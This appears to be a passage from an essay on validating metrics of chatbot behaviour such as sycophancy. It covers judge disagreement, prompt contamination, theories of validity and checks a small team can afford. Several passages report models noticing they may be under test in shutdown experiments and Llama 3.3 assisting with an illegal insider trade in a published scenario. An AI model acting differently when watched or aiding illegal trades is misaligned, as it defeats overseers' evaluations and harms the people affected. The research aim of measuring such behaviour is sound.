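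For those changes, they had two other judges mark stored replies from seven models. On average, a Google judge's attainment scores were 0.037 higher than those of the original judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and an OpenAI judge's were 0.098 lower. All seven models' scores changed by more than 0.05 with the OpenAI judge. Gemma 2 9B's score varied most, with a range of 0.216 across the three judges.

The order of the models was much steadier. The two new judges ranked all seven identically, and each differed from the original judge on only one pair. Rhodes and Singer conclude that users can trust the ranking but should quote any score with its range across judges. This advice is sensible, although it keeps a metric that failed one of their five criteria as written. They also call the order invariant in their abstract, which overlooks the pair that swapped.

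Attainment for those two models differed by only 0.02, while it ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 across the study. Rankings are easy to reproduce when most models' scores are far apart. A bank that has narrowed its choice to two good models may be comparing scores as close as those of the pair that swapped, and its choice could then depend on which judge it used.

Claims about absolute rates are even less secure. Among the replies that all three judges marked, the original judge found that GPT-4o violated OpenAI's strict rules in 35.0%, the Google judge in 22.5% and the OpenAI judge in 42.5%.

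None of the five criteria requires agreement with people or with a different method, or a comparison with real use. Rhodes and Singer had an expert check whether each of 60 rules applied to an AI system and whether the software had extracted it faithfully, but the expert didn't check whether the judge's verdicts on replies were correct. The suite specifies a measure of stability under rewording, but Rhodes and Singer haven't yet run it.

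### Predicting behaviour in real use

The researcher's last step is to compare scores with what chatbots do for their users. A metric can pass the earlier steps and still fail this one, as when personality questionnaires gave consistent scores that didn't predict models' conduct. The comparison is difficult because real conversations are private, the effects of bad advice may take months to appear, and few chatbots have enough users to include in a correlation. The outcome also has to be measured independently of the test. If the same judge model rates both the test replies and the real ones, agreement may only reflect errors the judge makes in both.

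Validation is also harder because language models may recognise tests. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote that the notice might be part of the challenge, and Palisade's researchers suspected that models had recognised their most dramatic scenario as a test. This evidence shows that models sometimes consider whether they are being tested, but not how much this changes their behaviour. A model can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them, so counting such remarks may underestimate the problem.

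A researcher can reduce the risk that a model recognises her test by basing it on real requests, with the users' consent and without identifying details. She can then ask people to tell the test prompts from real ones. If they are right 90% of the time, a model probably can tell them apart too. If they do no better than chance, that is mildly reassuring, though a model may notice patterns that people miss. The clearest evidence against the metric would be a difference in behaviour between obvious tests and realistic prompts that make the same request.

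Published prompts can also enter training data, along with discussions of how other models responded to them. Researchers examined this in 2026 with an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. They wrote 200 versions of the prompt in four length classes and ran each one 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 never assisted with the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 assisted in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3's rate rose from 0% with much shorter versions to around 30% with slightly shorter ones.

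The researchers suspect that publication created a blind spot around the original prompt. They may be right, but versions of similar length also produced high rates, so length could explain some of the difference. Shortening a prompt substantially may also remove details that put pressure on the model. The researchers had no direct evidence that either model was trained on the scenario, and the original dataset carried a marker meant to keep it out of training data.

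If contamination is the cause, it made these models look worse than they would on fresh prompts. People usually worry that a model will look better because it has learned the approved answer. Since the error can go either way, a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. To detect it, she can write twice as many prompts as she needs, publish a random half and keep the other half private. If scores on the two halves later diverge, the published half no longer measures what it used to.

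Developers can also train directly against a score. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small models. When the agents worked to improve results on a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. When they had to improve results on three to five differently framed benchmarks at once, the best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and, usually, in multi-turn conversations with an auditing model.

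As with Gulliksen's coached pupils, a developer should check whether the improvement also appears on tests that played no part in training. But the unseen benchmark and the audit are still tests, so improvement on them doesn't establish that users would notice a difference.

### Three accounts of what validity is

Researchers who accept all nine kinds of evidence can still disagree about when validation is complete. For Cronbach and Meehl, validation means checking scores against the network of laws that gives a construct its meaning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defends this account for language model capabilities.

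Freiesleben proposes four steps. Researchers first set out how a capability relates to simple tasks and to other capabilities. They then build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the benchmarks into capability scores and test whether those scores correlate as predicted, and finally resolve any conflicts. His example uses a theory of human intelligence in which reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If a model's reasoning score is extremely high and its working-memory score is very low, either a benchmark or the theory is flawed. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature.

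Freiesleben's approach is harder to apply to sycophancy, because there is no established theory of what it should correlate with. Experts disagree on which behaviours count as sycophancy, and existing metrics often rank models differently. He admits that a network developed for people may need revision for models, but he thinks it is a good start because users understand words like "reasoning" in the human sense.

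Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, starts from what someone wants to conclude. The tester writes out each inference between the answers and the conclusion, along with its assumptions, then checks whether the argument is complete and plausible. For the sycophancy rating, the inferences might run like this:

1. The judge rated these replies correctly.
2. Other replies to similar requests would get similar ratings.
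3. The chatbot behaves the same way with real users.
4. The developer should therefore release the new version.

Whether a rating is adequate depends on its use. A developer who uses it to choose transcripts for people to read needs only the first inference to hold, and only roughly. A regulator who sets a maximum score needs the first three inferences to hold, and also needs the score to mean the same thing for every company's chatbot. Freiesleben objects that Kane's account doesn't explain what the construct is, and notes that Kane himself turns to networks of relations when a construct is theoretical.

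*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, a rating that measures warmth is invalid for sycophancy even if warmth and sycophancy are strongly correlated.

Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Research on models' internal workings has so far mostly explained narrow behaviours. He also considers a weaker version, in which the capability is the behaviour itself, but objects that one behaviour doesn't cause another.

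That objection matters less for behavioural metrics. The share of bad plans that a chatbot endorses clearly exists once someone has specified the requests and defined a bad plan. This share has to cause the score, but it doesn't have to cause any other behaviour. Experiments can test whether it causes the score by changing the endorsements while keeping length and tone constant. Freiesleben's objection is much stronger for self-preservation, which people use to explain behaviour as well as to describe it.

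The causal account gives the clearest goal for a metric of a specified behaviour, and predicted differences with good controls are the most direct evidence that the metric meets it. Kane's account is more useful for judging how much more evidence a particular decision needs. A network of relations becomes necessary when the metric's name implies more than the behaviour the test observed.

### How far current practice falls short

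Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new benchmarks of language models and narrowed them to 445, which 29 experts reviewed. Of these, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused material from human exams or other existing sources, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

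Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes arguments that a design better captured what users want. About 35% compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52. Most of the benchmarks measured capabilities or applications, and only 8.1% concerned alignment.

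Li and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in 17 influential papers that propose measures of social constructs, such as bias in texts. Eleven fully reported reliability. One fully showed that its measure agreed with an independent measure, one showed that its measure predicted an outside outcome, and none showed that its measure was distinct from nuisances such as topic and style. The sample is small and the standard is strict, but the pattern is plausible because the missing evidence is the hardest to collect.

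Li and colleagues propose that researchers publish five "validity cards" with each measure to make such gaps visible. The cards cover reliability, agreement with an independent measure, separation from nuisances, known groups and prediction of outcomes. The prediction card includes a control, which is an outcome that the measure should not predict. If a sycophancy rating predicted users' typing errors as well as it predicted their bad decisions, the researcher would have reason to suspect an artefact.

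### What a small team can afford

Two people with a few weeks can do more than a direction check, though they can't collect all this evidence. If they want to know whether a new version of their chatbot is less sycophantic than the old one, they could start by writing a definition of sycophancy and agreeing on 30 borderline cases. Then they could collect 200 replies, half from each version, and have three people label each one without knowing which version wrote it. At two minutes a label, that takes 20 hours in total. They can use the labels to check whether the judge agrees with people and whether its errors differ between the two versions.

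Next, they could write 50 contrast pairs and add two versions to each, one with a neutral rewording and one in which the chatbot agrees with a good idea for a good reason. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 50 pairs estimate the average difference to within about 0.7 points. Finally, they could have a judge from another company rate the stored replies, which requires no new conversations. They could also keep some prompts private for the next version.

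Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran checks on a similar scale in *Offloading Score*. Their metric estimates the share of a task's steps that a person saves by using an AI tool, so it measures users instead of models. When people reviewed a sample of the steps imagined for doing the task without the tool, they found more than 85% plausible. The score fell when the team removed AI-assisted steps from the records, though the formula makes that almost inevitable.

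They also ran an experiment with 40 developers, giving half of them one hour for a programming task and the other half four. Earlier research suggested that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. As predicted, the average score on the new metric was higher in the one-hour group, at 0.45 against 0.31 (p = 0.018). A simpler measure, the fraction of AI-written code that people kept, was also higher in that group, at 0.15 against 0.05 (p = 0.072). With 20 people per group, the study supports the new metric but provides little evidence that it is better than the simpler one.

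If the small team's own checks succeeded, it could report something like this: "On English-language requests for advice about plans, the new version endorses fewer bad plans than the old one. We found this with ratings from each of three readers and two judge models, and the difference is larger than the one we get from rewording. We have not tested whether the rating can compare our chatbot with other companies' chatbots, or whether our users now get better advice." These results would justify keeping the new version while the team collects more evidence, but not advertising it as the least sycophantic chatbot on the market.
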